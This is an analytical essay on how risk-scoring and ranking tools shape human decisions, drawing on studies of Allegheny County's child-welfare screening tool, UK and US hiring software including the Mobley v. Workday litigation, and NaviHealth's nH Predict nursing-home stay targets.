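When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, hotline staff either *screen in* the report, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. The law requires an investigation if the caller alleges bodily injury or sexual abuse. For reports of a more general risk to a child, state law lets the county choose whether to investigate (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The county uses the tool for these reports.

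The county introduced the tool in August 2016 to help staff use its records, which hold hundreds of items on the people named in a report. The records cover earlier contact with child protection, welfare benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. The score summarises these records but does not cover the call itself.

The first version used two statistical models. For each child in a report, one estimated the probability of placement outside the home, and the other the probability of another call to the hotline. The tool converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and showed staff the highest score any child received from either model. In an example from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), an older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for another call, and a younger child scores 7 and 11, so staff see a 15.

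A report carried a "mandatory screen-in" label if at least one child had a placement score of 18 or more. A high score for the likelihood of another call did not trigger the label, so staff could see a score of 20 without it. The department considered the model that predicted repeat calls less closely linked to serious abuse and neglect. It rolled out a second version of the tool in December 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). In its 2024 description of the tool, the department mentions only the probability that a judge will order a child's removal within two years.

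Suppose a teacher calls because two siblings have come to school hungry for weeks. The table follows the call under the first version's rules.

| Stage | What happens | Who can change the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call | A hotline worker takes down the teacher's account | The worker, whose questions may bring out an injury that the county must investigate |
| Records | The worker looks up the family in the county's data system | The worker, who may find something the score misses |
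| Score without the label | The screen shows a 15 | The worker, who can screen the report in or out |
| Score with the label | One child has a placement score of 18, and the screen shows a mandatory screen-in | The worker can screen it in alone, but needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out |
| Home visit | An investigator meets the family | The investigator, who decides whether to open a case |
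| Removal | A court considers taking a child into care | The judge |

Without the label, the tool only recommends, but the label makes investigation the default. If the supervisor never responds, the worker cannot close the report, and an investigation is the only outcome left. Staff must justify closing a labeled report, but the rule does not require approval to investigate a family with a score of 2.

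### How staff treated wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) covers hotline decisions from January 2015, 19 months before the tool's launch, to December 2017. Its sample of 11,802 reports excludes those without a score, those the law required the county to investigate, and those about families with an open investigation.

Staff changed their decisions once they had the tool. They still screened in about 45% of reports, probably because the agency investigates as many as its resources allow, but they chose more high-scoring families and fewer low-scoring ones. After the launch, they screened in 71% of cases with a placement score high enough for the label, up from 58% before.

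The fault was in the database queries that supplied the tool's data. Some wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history in the system could appear to have none. The researchers found the wrong scores by comparing the scores staff had seen with those the model later produced from recalculated data. Most scores were right or nearly right.

Staff did not follow the tool blindly. Among families with the same displayed score, they screened in those whose score was correct at a different rate from those whose score was wrong.

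| What staff saw | Share screened in |
| --- | --- |
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | Around 30% |

The 66% includes cases with mistaken labels, so the share screened in must be higher among correctly labeled cases. Staff and their supervisors screened out the other 34% of cases that the tool labeled mandatory.

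These results are evidence against strong automation bias, but staff caught scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they screened in families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. The 57% screen-in rate for mistaken labels is also still above the 45% average for all reports. Some of those families may have had a correct score just below 18 and needed a visit anyway. Comparing right and wrong labels shows that staff could partly tell them apart, but it doesn't measure the label's influence, because nobody knows how many of the mislabeled families staff would have screened in without it.

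Investigators' findings support the staff's judgement. Among screened-in families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15% of the others.

The comparison may be flawed because the recalculated scores used later records, and details such as the suspected perpetrator's identity can change as a case develops. An investigation could itself cause such changes, which would make the staff's decisions look better informed than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered much less than the false zeros.

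They also found that, among reports that should have had the label, staff screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. That is reassuring about the fault, but if the label made no difference to these reports, it is unclear why their screen-in rate had risen from 58% to 71% when the tool arrived. Staff may have started to give family history more weight in every call. Or the families with understated scores may have faced unusually alarming allegations, which would have led to a visit anyway.

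### Racial gaps under the tool and under staff

In a 2022 paper, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that if the tool had made the decisions alone, Black children would have been investigated far more often than white children. They found a much smaller gap in the decisions staff made with the tool.

In April 2022, county employees disputed the data, telling the team that the variable identifying each child contained errors and that the county used a different dataset for its own analysis. Ten days later, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reported the results of rerunning every analysis on the county's data.

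| | Original analysis | Revised analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool alone: Black and white children screened in | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Gap | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool: Black and white children screened in | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Gap | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accurate decisions, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accurate decisions, staff with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

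The main finding held, since the staff's gap was still about 11 points smaller than the tool's. The accuracy result reversed, and the team no longer concludes that either the tool or the staff is more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair to the staff, who were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

The tool's racial gap depends on which ratings would have triggered an investigation. The figures for the tool alone match the shares of children it rated high-risk, so they assume that all of those children would have been investigated. That is 58% of children in the revised data, well above the share staff investigated. If only the mandatory label had triggered an investigation, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children would have been screened in. The gap would have been smaller in percentage points, at 11.7, but larger in relative terms, with Black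 children 56% more likely than white children to be investigated instead of 36%.

In the revised data, staff screened in 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children before the tool existed, a gap of 7.8 percentage points. With the tool, the gap was 7.1 points. Staff may have noticed a bias in the scores and deliberately corrected it, but the overall figures would look much the same if they had kept to their earlier practice.

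### A randomised trial without a mandatory label

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. The trial could compare similar families with and without a score, which the Allegheny studies could not do. Between November 2020 and March 2022, it randomly assigned households to have their score shown to staff or hidden. Households kept their assignment if someone reported them again. The trial covered 4,681 children.

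Teams of about five social workers discussed each report until they agreed whether to investigate. The score again ran from 1 to 20, and it estimated the chance of removal within two years, from less than 0.5% for a score of 1 to 48% for a score of 20. The teams already had access to nearly all of the information behind it. The score came with no mandatory label, and nobody faced consequences for ignoring it. Teams still wrote it down in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

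Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the tool had not used. Children in the group with visible scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, an average of about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. This result just missed the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit was also 0.05 standard deviations lower in this group (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six components in advance, but not the index. They found no significant change in later reports or in removals to foster care.

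Teams achieved this by investigating different families. They did not investigate more families overall, or investigate high-scoring children more often. Among children whom the teams screened out, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower if the team had seen the score. The agency had not investigated these children, so the teams must have become better at recognising who did not need a visit. Among the children they screened in, the share found by investigators to have an injury rose from 6% to about 11%.

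Grimon and Mills think the benefit arose because the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for the current allegation. In the discussion notes, teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes. Almost all the benefit came from complicated reports, such as those where the team had noted that something was unclear.

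A high score also doesn't show that another investigation would help. The agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year, so one more investigation may have added little. This is an argument against Allegheny's default, which treats high predicted risk as enough reason to investigate unless a supervisor agrees otherwise. Grimon and Mills simulated what would have happened if a high score had forced an investigation, and concluded that the teams probably did better when they were free to choose. They relied on a simulation because the law did not allow a trial in which the algorithm decided alone.

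The trial also offers limited evidence about race, since its sample included only 170 Black children. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, but with it the rates were similar. Grimon and Mills cite two other evaluations that found smaller racial disparities after an algorithm was introduced. These findings are compatible with those of Cheng's team, because staff using a tool can have a smaller racial gap than either staff without one or the tool alone.

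One reason for caution is that the trial belongs to a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who also led development of both this tool and Allegheny's. Staff elsewhere also seem to have made less use of such a score. Wildeman and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of staff discussions in Douglas County, another Colorado county with a similar tool. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it. They did not object to algorithms in principle.

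### Whether discretion adds information

Staff can improve on a score only if they know something relevant that it leaves out. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such knowledge at Georgia State University, where software flags students at risk and advisers decide how to help. In one example, based on a real case, a student has a medical condition that rules out walking long distances, so the adviser puts together a timetable of classes in nearby buildings. The software could not have suggested this because it had no information about the condition.

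They call an action *expertly targeted* if it meets three conditions:

- it improves the student's outcome;
- the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm did not have;
- it helps this student more than it would help someone to whom that information does not apply.

Recommending the same easy course to everyone would not qualify, even if grades rose.

Let *X* be the data available to the algorithm, *A* the adviser's action and *Y* a later result such as the student's grades. The test is whether *A* and *Y* are still related among students with the same *X*. If they are unrelated, advisers did not target the action expertly, unless two effects cancel out exactly, which is unlikely. But a relation does not prove expertise, because it would also appear if the action helped every student equally, or if advisers only picked out students who were going to do badly. Schechtman and colleagues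 prove that no analysis of *X*, *A* and *Y* alone can determine whether advisers targeted the action expertly, so they also read the advisers' notes.

The data come from five advisers who held 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 kinds of action they took. Five kinds passed the test. From this, the researchers estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly targeted with expertise. The notes show that advisers considered money problems, career goals and personal circumstances.

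The two-in-three figure is closer to an upper limit than a best estimate, since actions can pass the test without being expertly targeted. The advisers worked in a randomised trial, and their students graduated at a higher rate than the control group. But the trial compared a whole advising programme with ordinary advising, so it cannot isolate the value of discretion. The researchers also lacked the risk predictions that the advisers had seen, so they could not tell when an adviser had overridden one. The scoring fault in Allegheny is better evidence on overrides because the researchers there had both the displayed and correct scores.

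### What the default leaves to staff

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why Allegheny's staff could resist bad scores. Staff had heard the call, and they had the access and time to check the county's data system, which still held the correct family history when the tool was reading zeros. They had also learned to do the job before there was a score. The tool didn't explain its scores. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the original records.

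Workers still have this information when a case carries the mandatory label, but a worker who believes the score is wrong must also convince a supervisor before screening the case out. The supervisor may not have heard the call, and either of them could be blamed if the child later comes to harm. Investigating is easier for a worker who is only fairly sure that the score is wrong. Staff still screened out 34% of labelled cases in the first 17 months, which shows that they could manage this burden.

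The default may have become stronger since. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) examined a later version of the tool. Staff became substantially more likely to screen in children in its highest-risk category, called the High Risk Protocol. But the share of screened-in children whose families the county accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points, even though their average risk score rose. This could mean the default was sending investigators to families who did not need a case. However, the county changed other policies at the same time, and acceptance also fell for abuse reports that it must investigate regardless of score, so the default is unlikely to account for the whole decline.

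In October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described the tool as in use by hotline staff and supervisors. In July, *The Number That Knocks*, an advocacy newsletter by the PMC Intelligence Desk (2026), reported that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination by a Pittsburgh-area tool had been open since 2022 without public findings.

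The staff who caught the wrong scores in 2016 and 2017 had all worked without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not know whether people hired later would do as well. After ten years, those later hires probably make up much of the hotline's staff.

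## How hiring software decides which applicants a recruiter sees

The hotline staff in Allegheny County handled every call, so they had a chance to notice when a score looked wrong. But a recruiter with several hundred applications may read only those that software ranks highest, and then she can choose only from that shortlist.

### From applications to a shortlist

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence on recruitment software from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers took part voluntarily, and the exercise was not an audit or investigation (ICO, *Recruitment rewired*, 2026).

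Employers tended to use the tools before candidates had met anyone from the company. In an example from the *Key findings* chapter of the ICO's report, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles and gives everyone who meets the basic requirements a personality assessment.

The software usually starts by scoring how well each applicant fits the role, based on CVs, written answers, interview transcripts or behavioural games. The recruiter sets the weights for traits such as adaptability. Applicants are then ranked by score, so each person's place depends on who else applied. Only those above a cut-off go forward. The employer may set the cut-off in advance, or it may fall wherever the recruiter runs out of time, such as after the twentieth name.

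Some employers also use "kill questions", yes-or-no questions about requirements such as the right to work in the UK. A wrong answer ends the application automatically. This filter is an acting system by the do-nothing test, because the applicant is rejected even if nobody opens the file. The ICO does not regard the result as a decision, reasoning that the software enforces a fixed rule without evaluating the applicant.

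### A worked example with 500 applicants

Suppose 500 people apply for a job and the recruiter sees the 20 with the highest scores. Group A has 167 applicants and group B has 333, and the two groups are equally qualified. Members of group A have a 6% chance of reaching the list, compared with 3% for members of group B, so the list contains about ten people from each group.

An applicant's chance of getting a job is

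P(hired) = P(shown) × P(hired if shown).

If the recruiter hires four of the 20 and treats everyone on the list alike, each person shown has a 20% chance of being hired. The overall chance is 0.06 × 0.2 = 1.2% for a member of group A and 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.6% for a member of group B. The recruiter therefore hires from group B at half the rate of group A, even though she treats everyone she sees fairly.

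She would also find it hard to notice a problem, because each group makes up half of her list and about half of her hires. Only someone who knows that group B sent in twice as many applications as group A could see the disparity. To cancel it out, she would have to choose group B's members at twice the rate of group A's, treating people on the list unequally to correct a ranking she has no reason to doubt.

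A modest bias in the scores can produce this result. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, chances of 6% and 3% imply that the groups' average scores differ by about a third of a standard deviation. If the recruiter instead read enough applications to see half of group A, she would also see about 37% of group B. She would have to read roughly 207 applications, but group A applicants would be only about 1.3 times as likely to be seen as group B applicants, rather than twice as likely. The same scoring error therefore does more harm when the shortlist is short, which is also when the employer saves the most time.

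### How far down the list managers read

The example assumes that the recruiter never looks past the twentieth name, and the ICO's evidence suggests that this is often close to the truth. According to *Meaningful human involvement*, another chapter of the ICO's report, the evidence frequently suggested that hiring managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Most employers had nonetheless told the regulator that their tools only supported decisions, because managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand.

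In a case study from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a tool rates candidates red, amber or green and gives the manager access to all their answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager makes the final click. The same manager may carefully consider a green candidate in the same hiring round.

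The tool in this case study is still a recommending system by the do-nothing test, because a red candidate stays in the process until the manager clicks. The ICO is asking whether the manager exercised any judgement, which UK law calls *meaningful human involvement*. Neither classification measures the tool's influence, because with 100 applicants for every job, most red candidates would not have been hired anyway.

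The regulator contrasts this with a recruiter who reviews every score, profile and set of answers, consults other material such as CVs, and then decides on each candidate. This keeps every candidate under consideration, but it takes much of the time the employer bought the software to save. The ICO acknowledges this tension and expects employers either to involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or to apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

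Those safeguards include telling candidates about automated decisions. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that candidates can also contest a decision and ask for a person to review it. Many employers in the study did not think they were making automated decisions, so they had not told candidates or set up the required safeguards. Many did have ordinary procedures for challenging a rejection, which the ICO considers a good starting point.

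The ICO's findings are qualitative. It does not report how many of the employers neglected low-scoring candidates, and it did not study who got the jobs. It cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

### The agenda-setter model

A recruiter who dislikes her shortlist could read the other 480 applications, but at one minute each, that would take eight hours. Whoever draws up the shortlist has more power when this alternative is less attractive.

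In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled local spending referendums. An official such as a school superintendent, whom they call the agenda setter, proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law usually specifies. The agenda setter wants the largest budget that a majority will approve.

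Take the simplest case, with one approver. The fallback is 0, the approver would most like 5, and the proposer would most like 10. If the approver judges each outcome by its distance from 5, it accepts a proposal *x* whenever

|*x* − 5| ≤ |0 − 5|,

which is true of anything from 0 to 10. A budget of 10 is as far from 5 as a budget of 0, so the approver is no better off with it than with nothing. The model assumes that people who are indifferent vote yes, so the proposer asks for 10 and gets it. The approver has an absolute veto and gains nothing from it.

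A better fallback would help the approver. With a fallback of 2, the approver rejects anything above 8, and with a fallback of 4, anything above 6. For any fallback *s* below 5, the highest acceptable proposal is 10 − *s*. Romer and Rosenthal prove a version of this for majority votes. As long as the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the approved budget. Oddly, most voters may therefore be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them, because voters then no longer face the threat of having no service at all.

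Romer and Rosenthal suggested Oregon school budgets as a possible test. Districts there could levy a certain amount without a vote but needed annual approval for anything more. That amount grew by 6% a year from a base related to each district's 1916 spending, so districts had very different fallbacks for reasons that current officials did not control.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal defers to the proposer because she doesn't know enough to choose for herself. The approver in this model knows exactly what it wants and what each proposal is worth, but still ends up with 10 because it has no right to put 5 on the ballot.

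A recruiter's fallback is to leave the job vacant or search the remaining applications. If the vacancy is urgent, she will accept a worse shortlist than she would with time to spare. But she has more freedom than Oregon's voters, since she can choose among 20 people and can open the twenty-first file. Ranking software also has no budget to maximise. Its settings come from an employer or a vendor, who may want much the same candidates as she does. The model therefore shows how far a proposer could depart from the approver's wishes, but not whether any proposer does so.

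An employer could reduce the software's influence by making it easier for the recruiter to look beyond the list, for instance by adding ten applications chosen at random from the 480 left off it. If the recruiter regularly wanted to interview some of these applicants, the employer would also learn that the ranking was missing good candidates.

### An experiment in which every candidate was visible

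Recommendations can also shape recruiters' choices when the software shows them every applicant. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, tested this with 528 people in the United States, recruited online. It examined whether human reviewers correct biased software, since most companies that use AI in hiring rely on such reviewers. In a 2024 survey cited in the paper, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

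Participants chose candidates for one of 16 jobs, half of them high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. In each round they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The researchers signaled race through names and membership in student or ethnic associations. Earlier raters had judged these four candidates' work histories to be similar in quality. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers dropped any round in which a participant picked him.

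A participant who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to pick two from one group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often the two were white.

All participants did the first round without recommendations. In the next three rounds, they saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers simulated these recommendations. They took the moderate rates from tests of three real language models and also ran a version with the direction of the bias reversed. Severely biased recommendations included candidates from only one group. The table gives the estimated results for high-status jobs.

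| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants' chance of favouring white candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | Equal | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants' choices did not differ significantly from the system's recommendations when its bias was moderate, and differed slightly when its bias was severe. For low-status jobs, participants favoured white candidates 85% of the time when the system recommended only white candidates, and 14% of the time when it recommended no white candidates.

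Because the experiment includes choices made without recommendations, it measures how much the recommendations changed people's choices, not just how often people agreed with them. For high-status jobs, severely biased recommendations shifted choices by about 40 percentage points in either direction. People always made the choices without recommendations first, so practice or tiredness could explain a small part of the difference.

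The candidates' equal quality probably matters more. Participants could follow the recommendations without choosing a worse candidate, and may have used them to break a tie. The results therefore don't show that people would pick a clearly worse applicant because software recommended him. But ties and near-ties are common among the top applicants in a large pool, where a slight influence can decide who gets an interview.

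Most participants were not professional recruiters, and no real job depended on their choices. In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues found no sign that hiring experience changed the results. They recommend studies with experienced recruiters, who might behave differently.

One possible remedy was an *implicit association test*, which measures how quickly people pair racial groups with ideas such as high status. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% when participants took this test first, but the evidence in the paper is weaker than that suggests. The effect of task order varied significantly with the status of the job, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. For high-status jobs, preference for Black or Hispanic candidates tended to rise by about 13% among people who took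 the test first. In the comparison of white and Asian candidates, the main change was a similar fall in preference for Asian candidates for low-status jobs. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices.

Distrusting the software only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49% when it contradicted them. They may have recognised the familiar bias and missed the unfamiliar one. If so, training that covers only well-known stereotypes would have limited effect.

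### Mobley v. Workday

If the recruiter's choice depends so much on the software, its supplier may share responsibility for the result. That is the central issue in Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against Workday, which sells personnel software to employers. According to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has disabilities, claimed that Workday's software had rejected him for between 80 and 100 jobs.

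Workday argued that it was a software provider that helped customers screen applicants, not an employment agency. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Mobley replied that Workday was an employment agency because it had the power to control access to jobs. In January 2024 the court dismissed his complaint for not alleging enough facts to support this, but let him amend it. Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicants' Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes the theories he added, including that Workday was liable as the employers' *agent*, meaning someone they had given part of their own job to.

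On 12 July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Workday had argued that its tool only implemented the employers' criteria. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Lin held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the rejection and advancement of candidates to Workday, and that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

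In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on a motion to dismiss, so it asked whether the plaintiff would have a claim if the allegations were true. It made no finding on whether Workday's software rejected anyone or discriminated. The opinion cites the complaint's quotation from Workday's website about "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Whether the software acted or only recommended depends on whether an employer had set it up to reject applicants without any further step.

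Mobley's remaining claims alleged *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it to. He then asked to notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join his claim under the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Workday objected that it did not offer employment recommendations at all, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It also argued that there was no uniform policy, because employers could turn features on or off and the effects varied between employers, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

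Lin granted preliminary certification on 16 May 2025, finding that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a unified policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Mealey's' *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025) reports her view that a ranking could count as a hiring recommendation. According to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2025), the applicants' shared injury was that the system allegedly forced them to compete on unequal footing.

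This account of the injury fits the example of the 500 applicants. Members of group B are worse off as soon as the ranking halves their chance of reaching the list, even if the recruiter treats everyone she sees fairly. The size of the harm still depends on how many applications the employer reads. An employer who reads them all may undo most of the effect of a biased ranking, while one who stops after 20 names will not.

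The certification was also provisional. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard as a "low bar", and Workday can ask the court to break up the collective after the parties exchange more evidence. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. That number does not show how many of those applicants were over 40, or how many would have fared better with a different ranking.

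HR Dive reports that in March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants. She dismissed some claims under California law, and the plaintiffs then amended their complaint to connect Workday's conduct more closely to the state.

Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 let the amended California claims go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain her reasoning in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and controlled its tools at its Californian headquarters, and scored and rejected applicants from there. Workday argued that its liability as an agent depended on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. Workday therefore cannot escape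 the California claims just by showing that its customers are not liable.

Lin also allowed one plaintiff to argue that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck out a theory about how Workday hires its own staff. Both went beyond the amendments she had authorised, so she did not decide whether they had merit.

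Workday denies the allegations. A spokesperson told ITPro that the company's tools do not make hiring decisions, that customers keep full control of the process, and that the technology considers only job qualifications. Even if customers have full control, the rankings could still influence whom they hire. To determine how much, the court would need evidence about which features each employer turned on, how far down the lists recruiters read, and how often applicants in each age group ranked high enough to be seen.

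Before any trial on those facts, Workday sought an early appeal over whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Lin refused to allow it on 6 July 2026, reasoning that a mid-case appeal would not move the litigation forward, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

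## A predicted discharge date used as a target in nursing-home care

An employer can get staff to follow a prediction by measuring how closely they keep to it. NaviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital stays for several US health insurers, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient would stay in a nursing home. An estimate could not by itself stop payment for anyone's care. But the company set targets for how far actual stays could exceed the estimates, according to internal documents that journalists obtained.

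The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide coverage under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. The government pays the insurers a set amount per member, so they gain when a member uses less care. The plans must cover the same basic services as traditional Medicare, which typically allows up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. According to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a nursing-home stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average in 2022, while 30 days of home health visits cost about $1,907.

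Much of the public evidence about nH Predict comes from four articles that Casey Ross and Bob Herman published in the health news outlet STAT in 2023. The articles, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, are based on internal documents, court filings and interviews. Most of the current and former employees interviewed spoke anonymously.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

A case manager enters the patient's main diagnosis and other medical problems, then answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon and how much help he needs to get to the toilet. The tool also uses the patient's age and living situation. It finds similar cases in a database of 6 million past patients and produces a report with an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated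 a stay of 17 days within a few minutes.

STAT reported that the estimate is based on an average. Suppose the database contained ten similar patients, who stayed 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 18, 22, 25 and 30 days. Their average stay is 16.6 days, a reasonable figure for planning. But if the insurer stopped paying for all ten after day 17, the four who stayed longer would lose coverage for a total of 27 days.

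The past stays may also be a poor guide to how much care people needed. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that the length of a stay depends on family support, access to the home and what the patient can afford. If someone left after 12 days because they ran out of money, the database shows a 12-day stay whether or not that person had recovered.

When STAT investigated, NaviHealth had published no study of the tool's real-world accuracy and would not fully describe the data behind it. Several former employees found the tool helpful for understanding a patient's condition but objected to how managers used it.

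### From the estimate to a payment denial

STAT's articles describe roughly this sequence:

1. While the patient is in hospital, a case manager runs nH Predict to gauge what kind of care she will need next.
2. When she arrives at the nursing home, the case manager runs it again and gets a predicted discharge date.
3. The case manager discusses the date with the patient and the nursing home on the first visit, and times reviews of her progress to fit it.
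4. As the date approaches, the case manager either asks for more time or recommends a denial. The case manager is supposed to speak to the patient and the nursing home again 24 to 48 hours before a denial.
5. A physician employed by NaviHealth makes the decision.
6. If the physician decides against her, the patient receives notice that payment will stop.

nH Predict is a recommending system by the do-nothing test, because a denial requires a physician's decision. But once a denial notice arrives, payment stops unless the patient gets the decision changed.

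Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman from Wisconsin, went through this process in June 2019 after shattering her left shoulder. The tool predicted that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the seventeenth day. According to records STAT obtained, NaviHealth's assessments had repeatedly referred to the prediction. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director cited it again in asserting that Walter had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria.

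Walter lived alone, and her medical notes showed that she was in extreme pain and could not dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. She spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, to continue her care. More than a year later, the federal judge who heard her appeal found the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that she was owed thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment.

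The Senate subcommittee describes a document that matches this case, though it does not name the patient. The document shows an admission on 3 June 2019 and a predicted stay of 16.6 days, based on "similar patients". The patient's attorney said the denial came on day 17.

The quoted part of the ruling does not settle how much the prediction influenced the insurer's decision. The medical director could have reached the same conclusion without the tool. But the denial is hard to explain by the patient's recovery alone, because it came on day 17, after a prediction of 16.6 days, and her notes showed that she still needed help to walk.

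### The 3% and 1% targets

According to internal documents that STAT obtained, case managers in 2022 had a target of keeping their patients' total days in nursing homes less than 3% above the total the tool predicted. In 2023 the target was less than 1%. It applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the tool predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, their combined stays had to be less than 101 days to meet the 2023 target.

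One case manager told STAT about a list of 27 patients. If the tool predicted 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days. A 3% margin would allow about 14 extra days across the list, and a 1% margin fewer than five. One patient who needed another week of intravenous antibiotics would exceed the 1% margin unless someone else left early.

The two targets may not be directly comparable. The 2023 document included "short stays", in which a patient soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, but the 2022 document did not mention them. If the company counted these stays at their actual length, a patient who got sicker and returned to hospital after three days of a predicted 17 would improve the case manager's figures and free up 14 days for other patients.

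A NaviHealth spokesperson did not deny that the 1% target existed. She said it used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. She added that if case managers missed it, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons. Former case managers said that supervisors were intensely focused on the number and that missing it could lead to discipline or dismissal. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals that included the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines.

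### Why a physician's signature did not remove the default

The physicians had formal authority over denials, but the target applied to the case managers, who assembled the records and decided whether to press for more care. A case manager could accept the predicted date and let the process continue, but if she disagreed, she had to argue for an extension, and any extra days counted against her target. Former employees told STAT that most requests for extensions failed, and that managers questioned whether people who repeatedly made them needed retraining.

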